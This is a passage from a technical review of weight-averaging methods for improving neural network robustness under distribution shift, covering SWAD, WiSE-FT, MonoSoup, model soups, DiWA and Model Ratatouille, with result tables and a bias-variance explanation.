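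SWAD's averaging window improved accuracy more than averaging every step did, but the two worked best together. On two DomainBed data sets, averaging every hundredth step in the last fifth of training gave a mean accuracy of 81.6 percent, and averaging every step in that period gave 81.7 percent. Averaging every hundredth step in SWAD's window gave 82.2 percent, and full SWAD, which averages every step in the window, gave 83.0 percent.

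The table gives accuracy in percent on the domains left out of training, for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Data set | Ordinary training | Simple moving average | SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 87.5 | 88.1 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.2 | 79.1 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 50.3 | 50.0 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 46.0 | 46.5 |
| Mean | 63.3 | 66.5 | 66.9 |

These means somewhat overstate the benefit of averaging, which is really between two and three points. Cha and colleagues trained three times as long on DomainNet as in the experiments behind the first column. With that longer schedule, the mean for ordinary training rose to 64.2 percent. Ramé and colleagues ran both methods under the same conditions and got 64.6 percent with ordinary training and 66.6 percent with the simple moving average.

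That is still a good result on a benchmark where specialized methods had hardly beaten ordinary training. CORAL, the best specialized method that Cha and colleagues listed, scored 64.5 percent, and adding SWAD raised that to 67.3 percent. SWAD beats the simple moving average by only 0.4 points and has three more settings to tune, so the simple moving average is more practical. Cha and colleagues attribute the gains to flat minima, regions where the loss changes little around the solution, but Ramé and colleagues dispute this explanation.

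### Averaging a model with its own starting point

Fine-tuning can damage a pretrained network's abilities. CLIP, for example, learned from images and captions on the web and can classify photographs without fine-tuning. It compares an image with captions such as "a photo of a lemon" and picks the closest match, a method called zero-shot classification. Fine-tuning a large CLIP model on ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6 to 86.2 percent but lowered its mean accuracy on the five shifted test sets from 73.3 to 68.6 percent.

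Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, recovered the loss by averaging the two models. Their method, WiSE-FT, combines the pretrained parameters θ₀ and the fine-tuned parameters θ₁ into

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

where α lies between 0 and 1. Trying another value of α requires no further training.

If fine-tuning changes only the final linear classifier, this average is exactly a prediction ensemble. Let g(x) be the features that the frozen part of the network computes for an image x, and let W₀ and W₁ be the classifier's weights before and after fine-tuning. The class scores of the averaged model are

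g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α)g(x)ᵀW₀ + αg(x)ᵀW₁,

and the right-hand side is the weighted mean of the two models' scores. The equality applies to the raw scores, before the network turns them into probabilities. When fine-tuning changes every layer, the two are no longer equal. Even so, Wortsman and colleagues found that on ImageNet and all five shifted test sets, every mixture they tried did at least as well as the same mixture of the two models' accuracies.

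To measure the benefit, they used effective robustness. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet predicts accuracy on a shifted test set quite well. Let b(a) be the predicted shifted accuracy of such a network with ImageNet accuracy a. The effective robustness of a model f is then

ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − b(Acc_ref(f)),

where Acc_ref is accuracy on ImageNet and Acc_shift is accuracy on the shifted set. If networks with 80 percent on ImageNet usually score 60 percent on some shifted set, a model that scores 80 and 68 percent has an effective robustness of 8 points. The measure separates robustness from general improvement, since a better ImageNet classifier tends to do better on the shifted sets anyway. Zero-shot CLIP was the first method with substantial effective robustness on all five shifts, and ordinary fine-tuning reduced it.

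The next table shows the accuracy of the large CLIP model in percent for different values of α.

| Test set | α = 0 (pretrained) | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 84.2 | 86.8 | 87.0 | 86.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 77.5 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 90.3 | 89.4 | 86.1 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 64.6 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 57.9 |
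| ObjectNet | 68.5 | 72.1 | 71.1 | 68.1 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.6 | 81.0 | 79.9 | 75.2 | 65.4 |
| Mean of the five shifts | 73.3 | 77.1 | 76.9 | 74.1 | 68.6 |

With α = 0.5, the averaged model beats both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and in the mean of the five shifts. It is only slightly better than the fine-tuned model on ImageNet but 8.3 points better on the shifts, so most of the gain is effective robustness. WiSE-FT improved on earlier work on CLIP by 4 to 6 points on the shifts and 1.6 points on ImageNet. The pretrained and fine-tuned models have different features and make different errors, which may partly explain why averaging them works so well.

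Wortsman and colleagues tested six more shifts, again with α = 0.5. The table compares percent accuracy on the shifted data, except for the wildlife cameras, where it compares F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms.

| Shifted data | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, worst region | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| Wildlife cameras at new locations | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 |
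| CIFAR-10.1, a new test set for CIFAR-10 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10.2, another new test set | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 |
| Video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 |
| Video frames, YTBB-Robust | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 |

Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned models gained 1.7 to 23.2 points over the fine-tuned model and lowered accuracy on the fine-tuning distribution by at most 0.3 points. The largest gain recovered only part of the accuracy lost in fine-tuning, since the pretrained model alone did better on both video sets. The wildlife result is more surprising, because averaging added 6.2 points even though the pretrained model was very poor at this task.

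The best α depends on the test set, and finding it requires labeled data from the new source. For the large CLIP model, it was between 0.6 and 0.7 on ImageNet but near 0.3 on ImageNet-A. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the new data, because in their CLIP experiments the best single value improved on it by at most 0.5 points, averaged over the five shifts. This default works less well for some other models. For ALIGN, which resembles CLIP but learned from different data, the averaged model scored 3.4 points higher than the fine-tuned model on the shifts but 1.9 points lower on ImageNet. For the larger BASIC-L, the averaged model scored 83.4 percent on the shifts, slightly less than the pretrained model's 84.1 percent.

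WiSE-FT also makes the choice of training settings less important. Wortsman and colleagues compared two runs of a smaller CLIP model with a tenfold difference in learning rate. Their ImageNet accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but their accuracies under shift differed by as much as 8 points. None of the other settings they varied gave a better combination of the two accuracies than changing α.

An exponential moving average can include the same step back toward the pretrained model. If it starts from the pretrained parameters, its value after T steps is

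μ_T = βᵀθ₀ + (1 − βᵀ)θ̃,

where the exponent T is the number of steps and θ̃ is a weighted mean of the run's checkpoints. This is WiSE-FT with α = 1 − βᵀ, applied to an averaged run instead of its last checkpoint. For β = 0.9999 and 10,000 steps, α is about 0.63.

### Scaling strong and weak changes separately

WiSE-FT shrinks every change that fine-tuning made by the same factor. Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, propose a method, MonoSoup, that shrinks some changes more than others. The weights of a layer form a matrix, and the update D is the fine-tuned matrix minus the pretrained matrix W₀. Singular value decomposition writes the update as a sum of simple patterns,

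D = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the strengths of the patterns. MonoSoup puts the k strongest patterns into D_high and the rest into D_low. To choose k, it computes the effective rank exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ, and rounds it to a whole number. The effective rank is n if n patterns are equally strong and close to 1 if a single pattern dominates. A variant takes the smallest k for which the strong patterns contain 80 percent of the sum of the squared strengths.

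Two numbers then determine how much of each part to keep. The first is ρ = (σₖ₊₁/σ₁)², which compares the strongest of the weak patterns with the strongest pattern overall. The second is c = ‖D_low‖ / ‖D‖, the size of the weak part relative to the whole update. The new weights are

W₀ + λ_high D_high + λ_low D_low, with λ_low = ρ + (1 − ρ)c and λ_high = 1 − λ_low.

Suppose an update has three patterns with strengths 4, 2 and 1. Their squares are 16, 4 and 1, so the first two patterns contain 95 percent of the total, and the 80 percent variant treats only the third as weak. Then ρ is 0.06 and c is 0.22, which gives λ_low ≈ 0.27 and λ_high ≈ 0.73. Both factors are below 1, so MonoSoup moves the network back toward its pretrained weights, as WiSE-FT would with α = 0.73 for the strong patterns and α = 0.27 for the weak one.

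On ImageNet, simply deleting the weak patterns lowered accuracy on both the original and the shifted test sets, even when the remaining patterns contained 95 percent of the squared strength. For CLIP models fine-tuned on 20 mostly small tasks, however, keeping only 5 percent of the patterns in each layer preserved accuracy.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared MonoSoup with multi-run averages of a small CLIP model, using 70 fine-tuned networks from *Model soups*. A uniform soup averages all of them, while a greedy soup adds a network only if held-out accuracy does not fall. The table gives accuracy in percent.

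| Network | ImageNet | Mean of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network on ImageNet | 80.4 | 48.0 |
| The same network after MonoSoup | 80.3 | 48.9 |
| Best single network on the shifts | 78.1 | 50.7 |
| The same network after MonoSoup | 78.2 | 50.9 |
| Uniform soup of 70 | 79.9 | 51.4 |
| Greedy soup | 81.0 | 50.7 |

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues conclude that MonoSoup matches or exceeds the multi-run averages, but the table only weakly supports this. The network that was best on the shifted sets before MonoSoup beats the greedy soup on those sets by 0.2 points afterward, but it trails the greedy soup on ImageNet and the uniform soup on both measures. Finding this network requires labeled data from the shifted sets. An engineer without such data would pick the network that is best on ImageNet, which still trails the greedy soup on both measures after MonoSoup. MonoSoup helped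 weak networks most. The network with the lowest accuracy on the shifted sets improved from 36.7 to 42.8 percent.

MonoSoup did better in a second test, which used two networks whose fine-tuning started from CLIP's zero-shot classifier. It raised their accuracy on the shifts from about 47 to 53 percent, compared with 52.0 percent for a uniform soup of 48 networks and 50.8 percent for a greedy soup. The soups were still 0.8 to 1.5 points better on ImageNet. But WiSE-FT reached about 52.5 percent on the shifts with the same two networks, so most of the improvement does not depend on separating strong from weak patterns.

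MonoSoup also slightly improved language models. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions in three ways. MonoSoup raised scores by 0.7 to 1.9 points on two mathematics tests outside the training mixture. In another experiment, fine-tuning on English mathematics lowered the same model's mean score on mathematics problems in eight languages from 32.6 to 30.6 percent, and MonoSoup raised it to 33.8 percent.

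### What to try with one checkpoint

The five methods differ in what they require beforehand.

| Method | What it needs | Extra work | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWA | Access to the training run | A running copy of the weights, about 10 percent more memory | Learning rate and starting point |
| Simple moving average | Access to the training run | A running copy of the weights, updated at every step | Practically none |
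| SWAD | Access to the training run | The same, plus two to six times as many held-out checks | Nₛ, Nₑ and r |
| WiSE-FT | Pretrained and fine-tuned weights | One weighted sum | α |
| MonoSoup | Pretrained and fine-tuned weights | 3 seconds for a small CLIP model, 83 seconds for a language model with 14 billion parameters | None |

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compare those 83 seconds with the roughly 240 GPU-hours needed to fine-tune ten networks for a soup. But MonoSoup also needs one fine-tuned network, so it actually reduces compute about tenfold.

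For someone with one finished checkpoint, WiSE-FT with α = 0.5 is the best first attempt. It has worked with several families of image models since 2021, and in the 2026 comparisons its accuracy under distribution shift was within about a point of MonoSoup's. If held-out accuracy falls too far, a larger α will bring the model closer to the fine-tuned one. But the pretrained model must have a classifier for the same labels. If it has none, linear probing can supply one, but this must be done before fine-tuning so that both models share it.

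MonoSoup is a good second method to try because it takes seconds and needs no data. It also combines well with WiSE-FT. Averaging the weights of MonoSoup's output with those of the pretrained model gave better trade-offs between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy than WiSE-FT alone on all five shifts. If the fine-tuning run hasn't started yet, one can also keep a simple moving average of its weights and use the result as the fine-tuned model in WiSE-FT.

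## What does averaging many independent runs add?

Engineers usually fine-tune a network dozens of times with different learning rates, training lengths and other settings, then keep the network with the best held-out accuracy and delete the rest. A model soup instead averages networks from separate runs that share a starting point. It needs no extra training if the search was going to happen anyway. On data like the training data, a good soup beats the best single network by less than a percentage point. On shifted data, soups gained about three points for a small CLIP model and about two on DomainBed, although averaging within one run already provides most of the DomainBed gain.

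### Three recipes

The simplest recipe is the uniform soup, (θ₁ + … + θₖ) / k, the plain mean of all k networks. It needs no data, but a few failed runs can ruin it. The greedy soup, which Wortsman and colleagues recommend, leaves such runs out:

1. Set aside some of the training examples. For ImageNet, about 2 percent of them were enough.
2. Rank the networks by their accuracy on these held-out examples, and start the soup with the best one.
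3. Average the next network in the ranking with those already in the soup, giving all of them equal weight.
4. If the held-out accuracy of this average is at least as high as before, keep the new network. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every network has had its turn.

Suppose four networks, A to D, have held-out accuracies of 80.0, 79.6, 79.1 and 76.0 percent. The table shows how the rule might treat them.

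| Next network | Average to test | Held-out accuracy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 80.0 | Start with A |
| B | (A + B) / 2 | 80.5 | Keep B |
| C | (A + B + C) / 3 | 80.3 | Discard C |
| D | (A + B + D) / 3 | 80.6 | Keep D |

The final soup is (A + B + D) / 3. It includes the weakest network and leaves out C, a better one, which can happen if there is a barrier between C and the others. The result also depends on the order in which the networks are tried, because the rule never tests C together with D. Held-out accuracy starts at the level of the best network and never falls, so the soup can't do worse than that network on the held-out examples, though it may on other data.

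A learned soup gives each network its own weight αᵢ. Gradient descent chooses these weights to minimize the loss on the held-out examples (xⱼ, yⱼ),

Σⱼ ℓ(β · f(xⱼ, α₁θ₁ + … + αₖθₖ), yⱼ),

where ℓ is the loss on one example and β adjusts how confident the predictions are. Wortsman and colleagues got better results when they forced the weights to be positive and add up to 1. They also tried a variant with separate weights for each layer. Both versions must hold all k networks in memory at once, which is a problem for large networks.

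### Results on ImageNet

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, 72 times on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. The learning rate ranged from 0.000001 to 0.0001 and the training length from four to sixteen passes through the data. The strength of the image distortions and the penalty on large weights also varied. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | ImageNet | Mean of the five shifts |
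|---|---|---|
| Best single network on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best single network | 79.89 | 43.87 |
| Uniform soup of all 72 | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup, networks in random order | 80.79 | 51.30 |
| Learned soup | 80.89 | 51.07 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Prediction ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Learned soup, separate weights per layer | 81.37 | 50.87 |
| Greedy prediction ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |

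The first two rows show the risk of picking one network, since the two networks are half a point apart on ImageNet but four points apart on the shifted sets. The greedy soup contains only five of the 72 networks and beats the best single network by 0.65 points on ImageNet and 2.92 points on the shifted sets. The uniform soup is slightly worse than the best network on ImageNet but has the highest accuracy on the shifted sets.

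The prediction ensemble is no better than the greedy soup on the shifts and only 0.16 points better on ImageNet, even though it runs every network on every image. It has other advantages, such as better-calibrated probabilities. Among the seven combinations in the table, higher accuracy on ImageNet nearly always goes with lower accuracy on the shifts. Choosing members or weights by ImageNet accuracy therefore seems to reduce robustness somewhat.

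A soup can also improve on careful tuning. Wortsman and colleagues tested this with ViT-G, a much larger network pretrained on about three billion images, whose fine-tuning settings they had adjusted by hand for the best single network. The greedy rule kept 14 of 58 fine-tuned networks. The soup of those 14 scored 90.94 percent on ImageNet, then a record, and 85.02 percent on the shifted sets. The network with the best held-out accuracy scored 90.72 and 84.38 percent. The single network with the highest mean on the shifted sets, which can be identified only with those sets' labels, scored 84.68 percent on them.

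The gains for ViT-G are small, but every network in the comparison was already an exponential moving average of its own run, so they came on top of averaging within runs. The 14 members of the average were trained with very different learning rates, loss functions and image distortions. The rule excluded networks from one variant of sharpness-aware minimization, a training method designed to find flat regions of the loss, because adding them caused a large drop in held-out accuracy.

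Soups also combine well with WiSE-FT, which moves a fine-tuned network part of the way back toward its pretrained weights. For the small CLIP model, both the uniform and the greedy soup gave better trade-offs between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under distribution shift than WiSE-FT gave with any single network. Applying WiSE-FT to the soups raised their accuracy under shift further. The benefit of soups depends on pretraining, however. The greedy soup gained less when Wortsman and colleagues repeated the search with a network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a smaller and less varied dataset than CLIP's.

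### DiWA and DomainBed

Ramé and colleagues tested soups on DomainBed with a method they call diverse weight averaging, or DiWA. It works as follows:

1. Take a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and give it a classifier that all runs will share.
2. Fine-tune it 20 times with different learning rates, penalties on large weights and dropout rates (the share of connections that training randomly switches off). The runs also differ in the order of examples, the random changes to images and the number of steps.
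3. From each run, keep the checkpoint with the highest held-out accuracy.
4. Average all 20 checkpoints, or use the greedy rule to select some of them. Ramé and colleagues call the second option restricted selection.

The held-out examples come from the training domains, so the procedure uses no data from the test domain. The settings must stay mild because extreme ones produce networks that can't be averaged. DomainBed's usual procedure also trains 20 networks but keeps only one, so DiWA with 20 runs takes the same amount of compute. The table gives mean accuracy in percent over five data sets for the two kinds of shared classifier.

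| Method | Random classifier | Linearly probed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, best of 20 runs | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| Simple moving average, best of 20 runs | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| Prediction ensemble of 20 runs | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| DiWA, restricted selection from 20 runs | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| DiWA, all 20 runs | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| DiWA, all 60 runs | 67.1 | 68.0 |

The best result, 68.0 percent, comes from averaging 60 runs. It is 2.4 points above ordinary training with the same kind of classifier, but the comparison is not quite fair. Ramé and colleagues repeated every experiment on three random splits of the data into training and held-out examples, with 20 runs per split. The 60-run average pools all three splits, so unlike the other rows, it has no error bars showing how much results vary between splits. It also takes three times as much training, and some of its runs learned from examples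 that others held out. With equal training, DiWA's advantage is 2.0 points.

A single run provides most of that advantage. The simple moving average combines checkpoints from one run and reaches 67.1 percent, so averaging 20 independent runs adds only 0.5 points. With a randomly initialized classifier, it adds 0.2 points. The 0.5-point gain comes from PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, where DiWA gained 0.6 to 0.9 points over the moving average. It gained nothing on VLCS or TerraIncognita.

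Ramé and colleagues also compared averages of networks from separate runs with averages of networks from one good run, using OfficeHome with art as the test domain. Both averages started at the same accuracy and improved as networks were added, up to 60, but the average of separate runs gradually became the more accurate one. To explain this, they counted the test images that only one of two networks got wrong and divided by the number that both got wrong. This ratio was higher for networks from different runs, and averaging improved accuracy more over the individual networks when the ratio was higher, as their decomposition of the error predicts.

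If averaging works better when the networks make different errors, then training them with different objectives should help too. Ramé and colleagues tested this on the same art images using ordinary training, Interdomain Mixup (which trains on blends of images from different domains), and CORAL (which makes the statistics of the network's features similar across domains). Averages of 20 networks trained with a single objective scored between 67.3 and 67.8 percent, while an average that mixed all three objectives scored 68.4 percent. With 60 networks, the mixed average reached 69.1 percent.

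### Reusing networks trained for other tasks

Even networks fine-tuned for different tasks can sometimes be averaged. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the pretrained CLIP model with six copies, each fine-tuned on a different data set, such as photographs of food, cars or textures. None of the copies had trained on CIFAR-100, but the average was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on it than the pretrained model. Because the tasks had different labels, Wortsman and colleagues froze the classifier during fine-tuning and built a new one for CIFAR-100 from its class names. How much a copy helped depended strongly on its data set.

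Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues (2023), in *Model Ratatouille*, use other tasks to make the members of a soup more varied:

1. Take a pretrained network.
2. Fine-tune copies of it on several auxiliary tasks, or download copies that other people have fine-tuned.
3. Replace the classifier of each copy with one for the target task, which comes from linear probing of the original pretrained network.
4. Fine-tune every copy on the target task.
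5. Average the results, with uniform or greedy selection.

The copies begin step 4 with different weights, but they all descend from one pretrained network, which is usually enough to keep them in the same basin. On DomainBed, Ramé and colleagues used the other data sets as auxiliary tasks. For OfficeHome, four of the 20 runs started directly from the ImageNet network, and four started from each of the copies fine-tuned on PACS, VLCS, TerraIncognita and DomainNet.

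| Method | Mean accuracy on DomainBed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, best of 20 runs | 65.6 |
| Auxiliary task first, best of 20 runs | 65.6 |
| Average of auxiliary networks as the starting point, best of 20 runs | 65.8 |
| Model soup, all 20 runs | 67.6 |
| Model Ratatouille, all 20 runs | 68.1 |
| Model soup, all 60 runs | 68.0 |
| Model Ratatouille, all 60 runs | 68.3 |

Training on an auxiliary task did not help on average when only one network was kept. It helped when the final step averaged networks with different training histories, but averaging them earlier lost most of the benefit. The gain over an ordinary soup was 1.0 point on OfficeHome and 0.8 on PACS, but at most 0.4 on the other three data sets.

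To test whether extra training explained Model Ratatouille's advantage, Ramé and colleagues trained the ordinary soup's members for longer on OfficeHome, but their average never caught up. Model Ratatouille's accuracy also rose with the number of auxiliary tasks. The method failed in some cases where both the auxiliary and target tasks were far from the ImageNet photographs used in pretraining. For example, averaging two networks failed on TerraIncognita's wildlife photographs when one of them had first learned to classify microscope images of cells. The same cell images did no harm when the target was OfficeHome.

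If somebody else has already published the auxiliary networks, Model Ratatouille needs no more training than an ordinary search over settings. Otherwise, half a point is a small gain for the additional training. Fuller, Green and Shelhamer (2026), in *Self-Soupervision*, also call the gain modest and propose a source of variety that needs no labels. They trained copies of a pretrained network for five more passes through the ImageNet images, each with a different self-supervised objective, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They then fine-tuned each copy separately at four learning rates and averaged all the resulting models.

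On ImageNet-C, a set of images with artificial corruptions such as blur, this uniform soup scored 32.3 percent, compared with 30.9 percent for a uniform soup made only with labeled data. On clean ImageNet images, the two soups scored the same. The improvement was larger when Fuller and colleagues ran the self-supervised training on corrupted images, which added about 3.5 points on ImageNet-C and 7 points on LAION-C, another set of corrupted images. This requires images from the new source, but not labels for them.

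### Similar enough to average, different enough to help

All these methods are meant to make networks more varied while still allowing them to be averaged. Ghyselincks, Mackenzie and Shelhamer (2026) studied this trade-off in detail in *When is Model Souping Tasty?*. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and saved a checkpoint every ten epochs. They then started four runs with different optimizer settings from each of 26 checkpoints, which produced 104 networks, and tested the midpoint of all 5,356 pairs.

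Averaging two networks was more likely to bring a gain when they had shared more epochs of training. But the largest gains came from pairs that separated at an intermediate point, because networks that share too much training are nearly identical and averaging them adds little.

A good predictor of success was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two networks' predictions differ. If the networks give an image's possible labels the probabilities p(y) and q(y), the divergence is

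Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / q(y)),

with the sum running over the labels. It is 0 if the predictions are identical. If one network gives two labels the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, it is about 0.23. Pairs with a high divergence failed, and pairs with a very low one gained little. Computing the divergence takes images but no labels, so an engineer could screen pairs cheaply before averaging them.

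Ghyselincks and colleagues also tested whether networks A and C average well when A averages well with B, and B with C. A and C usually did, but not always, as one would expect if most of these networks lie in one basin. This is encouraging for larger soups, but the experiment covered only pairs, with one architecture and one set of small images.

Studies of CLIP seem to disagree about how similar the averaged networks should be. Wortsman and colleagues measured the angle between two runs' updates to the pretrained weights, θ₁ − θ₀ and θ₂ − θ₀. They found that averaging helped more when the angle was larger, and that varying the seed, the learning rate or the image distortions increased the angle. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, by contrast, associate successful merges with updates that point in similar directions. They merged all 2,415 pairs of 70 of the published CLIP networks, and a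 substantial fraction of the merged networks did worse than their better member on both ImageNet and the shifts.

Wortsman and colleagues compared each average with the mean accuracy of its two members and left out the highest learning rates. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared each average with the better member, which is a harder test. If two networks score 80 and 75 percent and their average scores 79, the average is 1.5 points above their mean accuracy but 1 point below the better network.

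Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also used Model Stock, a merging method from 2024 that depends on the angle itself. For a layer with pretrained weights W₀ and updates D₁ and D₂ from two runs, the merged weights are

W₀ + λ(D₁ + D₂) / 2, with λ = 2 cos φ / (1 + cos φ),

where φ is the angle between the updates. If they point the same way, λ is 1 and the result is the plain average. If cos φ is 0.5, λ is about 0.67, and at a right angle it is 0, which restores the pretrained weights. The method treats what two runs agree on as useful and the rest as noise. Pairs at wide angles therefore lose much of their fine-tuning, which could make them look worse than they would in a plain average.

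Both results are compatible with the intermediate optimum that Ghyselincks and colleagues found. The optimizer also affects where the limit is. *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports that the amount of noise in the training steps helps predict when independently trained networks can be merged.

### Selection with and without shifted data

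The greedy rule chooses members by held-out accuracy on familiar data. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried a criterion that depends only on the weights. Their method starts with the network that has the best in-distribution accuracy and adds another if its update is similar enough, on average, to the updates of those already in the soup. On the CLIP networks, the resulting soups performed about as well as the greedy soup. There is no need to test each new average, but someone has to choose the similarity threshold.

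Labeled data from the new source would be more informative. Buades and Lisani (2026), in *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, show how much a small amount can change. Their search starts with a pretrained CLIP model and two fine-tuned copies:

1. Add the mean, or barycenter, of the two copies as a third candidate.
2. Move each candidate part of the way toward the pretrained model or away from it, by up to 80 percent of the distance between them, and keep any change that raises accuracy on the selection data.
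3. Add the mean of the three resulting candidates as a fourth.
4. Repeat the search with steps of at most 4 percent, and return the best candidate.

Their selection data were either held-out ImageNet images or 20 percent of one shifted set, and they tested on the remaining images. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column is the mean over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

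| Method | Selection data | ImageNet | Mean of three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | None | 63.3 | 47.2 |
| Better fine-tuned copy | None | 78.4 | 41.9 |
| Plain average of the two copies | None | 79.0 | 43.6 |
| Model Stock | None | 79.7 | 48.9 |
| Barycentric search | ImageNet | 79.5 | 47.5 |
| Barycentric search | ImageNet-A | 76.4 | 51.8 |
| Barycentric search | ImageNet-R | 71.3 | 51.4 |
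| Barycentric search | ImageNet-Sketch | 77.2 | 51.9 |

With only ImageNet data, the search did worse than Model Stock's fixed formula on both measures. Labels from any one of the shifted sets raised the mean by 2.5 to 3.1 points over Model Stock and improved accuracy on all three sets, except that selection on ImageNet-R slightly lowered it on ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNet accuracy fell by 2.5 to 8.4 points. Much of the improvement on the shifted sets may come from moving closer to the pretrained model. WiSE-FT does the same with a single fine-tuned copy, but Buades and Lisani did not compare against it.

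### How many runs, how varied, and which to keep

The spread of the training settings probably matters most, because too wide a spread can cancel the whole benefit of averaging. In the OfficeHome experiments, the average of networks trained with extreme settings could do worse than the individual networks. Variety is useful within the safe range. For ranges of optimizers, learning rates and image distortions, Wortsman and colleagues averaged only the two networks at the ends of each range. This average usually beat the best single network from anywhere in the range. The main exceptions involved a learning rate of 0.0001, which was too high. Spreading runs across settings known to work is therefore better than searching for one perfect setting.

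Adding runs helps less once there are several. Going from 20 to 60 runs tripled the training but raised DiWA's accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.4 points. The greedy soup of CLIP networks used only five members, though they were chosen from 72 candidates. In the Model Ratatouille experiments, five runs already gave a clear gain over ordinary fine-tuning. An engineer with limited compute could start with about five runs and add more only if half a point justifies the extra training.

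Without shifted data, the remaining choice is mostly between uniform and greedy selection. Uniform selection did slightly better under shift in the CLIP search and on DomainBed with a linearly probed classifier. Greedy selection can leave out too many runs. On TerraIncognita, it reduced Model Ratatouille's accuracy from 51.8 to 49.2 percent because it kept only a few runs that did well on the training domains. But greedy selection also protects against bad runs, and with a random classifier on the same data set, it raised DiWA's accuracy from 48.9 to 50.5 percent.

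Held-out accuracy is good for detecting a failed average. Ghyselincks and colleagues found that pairs that gained on ordinary images also tended to gain on corrupted ones, and their pairs ranged from complete failures to clear successes. Held-out accuracy is much less useful for ranking soups that all work, as the CLIP results show. A reasonable procedure is to discard runs with clearly poor held-out accuracy, average the rest equally, and check that the average does at least about as well as its members on held-out data. If it does much worse, the greedy rule can find a subset that works.

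## Why does averaging reduce errors on unfamiliar inputs?

Averaging several networks cancels errors that differ between them but not errors they share. Networks trained on the same data differ most on inputs unlike those data, because the training examples barely constrain their outputs there. Averaging therefore cancels more error on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Ramé and colleagues expressed this idea as a formula, which also shows when averaging helps little. An older explanation, that averaging finds flatter regions of the loss, accounts for fewer of the experimental results.

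### From averaged weights to averaged outputs

As the Taylor expansion in the section on separately fine-tuned networks showed, a weight average gives nearly the same outputs as a prediction ensemble when the networks are close together. The next term of the expansion gives the size of the gap. If dᵢ = θᵢ − θ̄ is the deviation of network i and ∇²f holds the second derivatives of the output, then for M networks

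ensemble − weight average ≈ (1/2M) Σ dᵢᵀ ∇²f(x, θ̄) dᵢ.

Suppose a network multiplies its input x by two weights in turn, so its output is w₁w₂x. Two copies with the weights (1.1, 1.1) and (0.9, 0.9) return 1.21x and 0.81x. Their ensemble returns 1.01x and their weight average returns x, a gap of 0.01x. If the copies are twice as far from their mean, at (1.2, 1.2) and (0.8, 0.8), the ensemble returns 1.04x and the weight average still returns x, so the gap is four times as large.

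Ramé and colleagues show that the gap in the loss is also of the order of the squared distance. Mathematical results on the errors of ensembles therefore apply to weight averages too, as long as the networks stay close. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that averages of separately pretrained language models scored close to random on standard benchmarks, while averages of models from continued pretraining slightly outperformed ensembles.

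### Which errors cancel

Imagine repeating a training run endlessly with new random choices, and let f̄(x) be the mean output of all these runs for an input x. If y is the correct output, the error has three ingredients:

- The bias is y − f̄(x), the error of the mean output.
- The variance is the mean of (f(x, θ) − f̄(x))², which measures how far a single run typically lands from the mean output.
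- The covariance is the mean of (f(x, θ) − f̄(x)) · (f(x, θ′) − f̄(x)) for two different networks θ and θ′ in the average. It is zero if their deviations are unrelated and equals the variance if their outputs are always identical.

The expected squared error of a single network is bias² + variance. In an ensemble of M networks, the deviation from f̄(x) is the mean of M separate deviations. Squaring this mean gives M² products, each divided by M². In M of them, a deviation is multiplied by itself, which gives the variance on average. The other M(M − 1) products combine two different networks and give the covariance. The expected squared error of the weight average, taken over the test inputs, is therefore

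bias² + variance/M + ((M − 1)/M) · covariance + locality.

The locality term accounts for the difference between the weight average and the ensemble. Its size depends on the expected squared distance between the weight average and the network farthest from it. The table omits this term and shows the expected error for three sets of invented values.

| Case | Bias² | Variance | Covariance | One network | 5 networks | 20 networks |
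|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied runs | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.140 | 0.092 | 0.083 |
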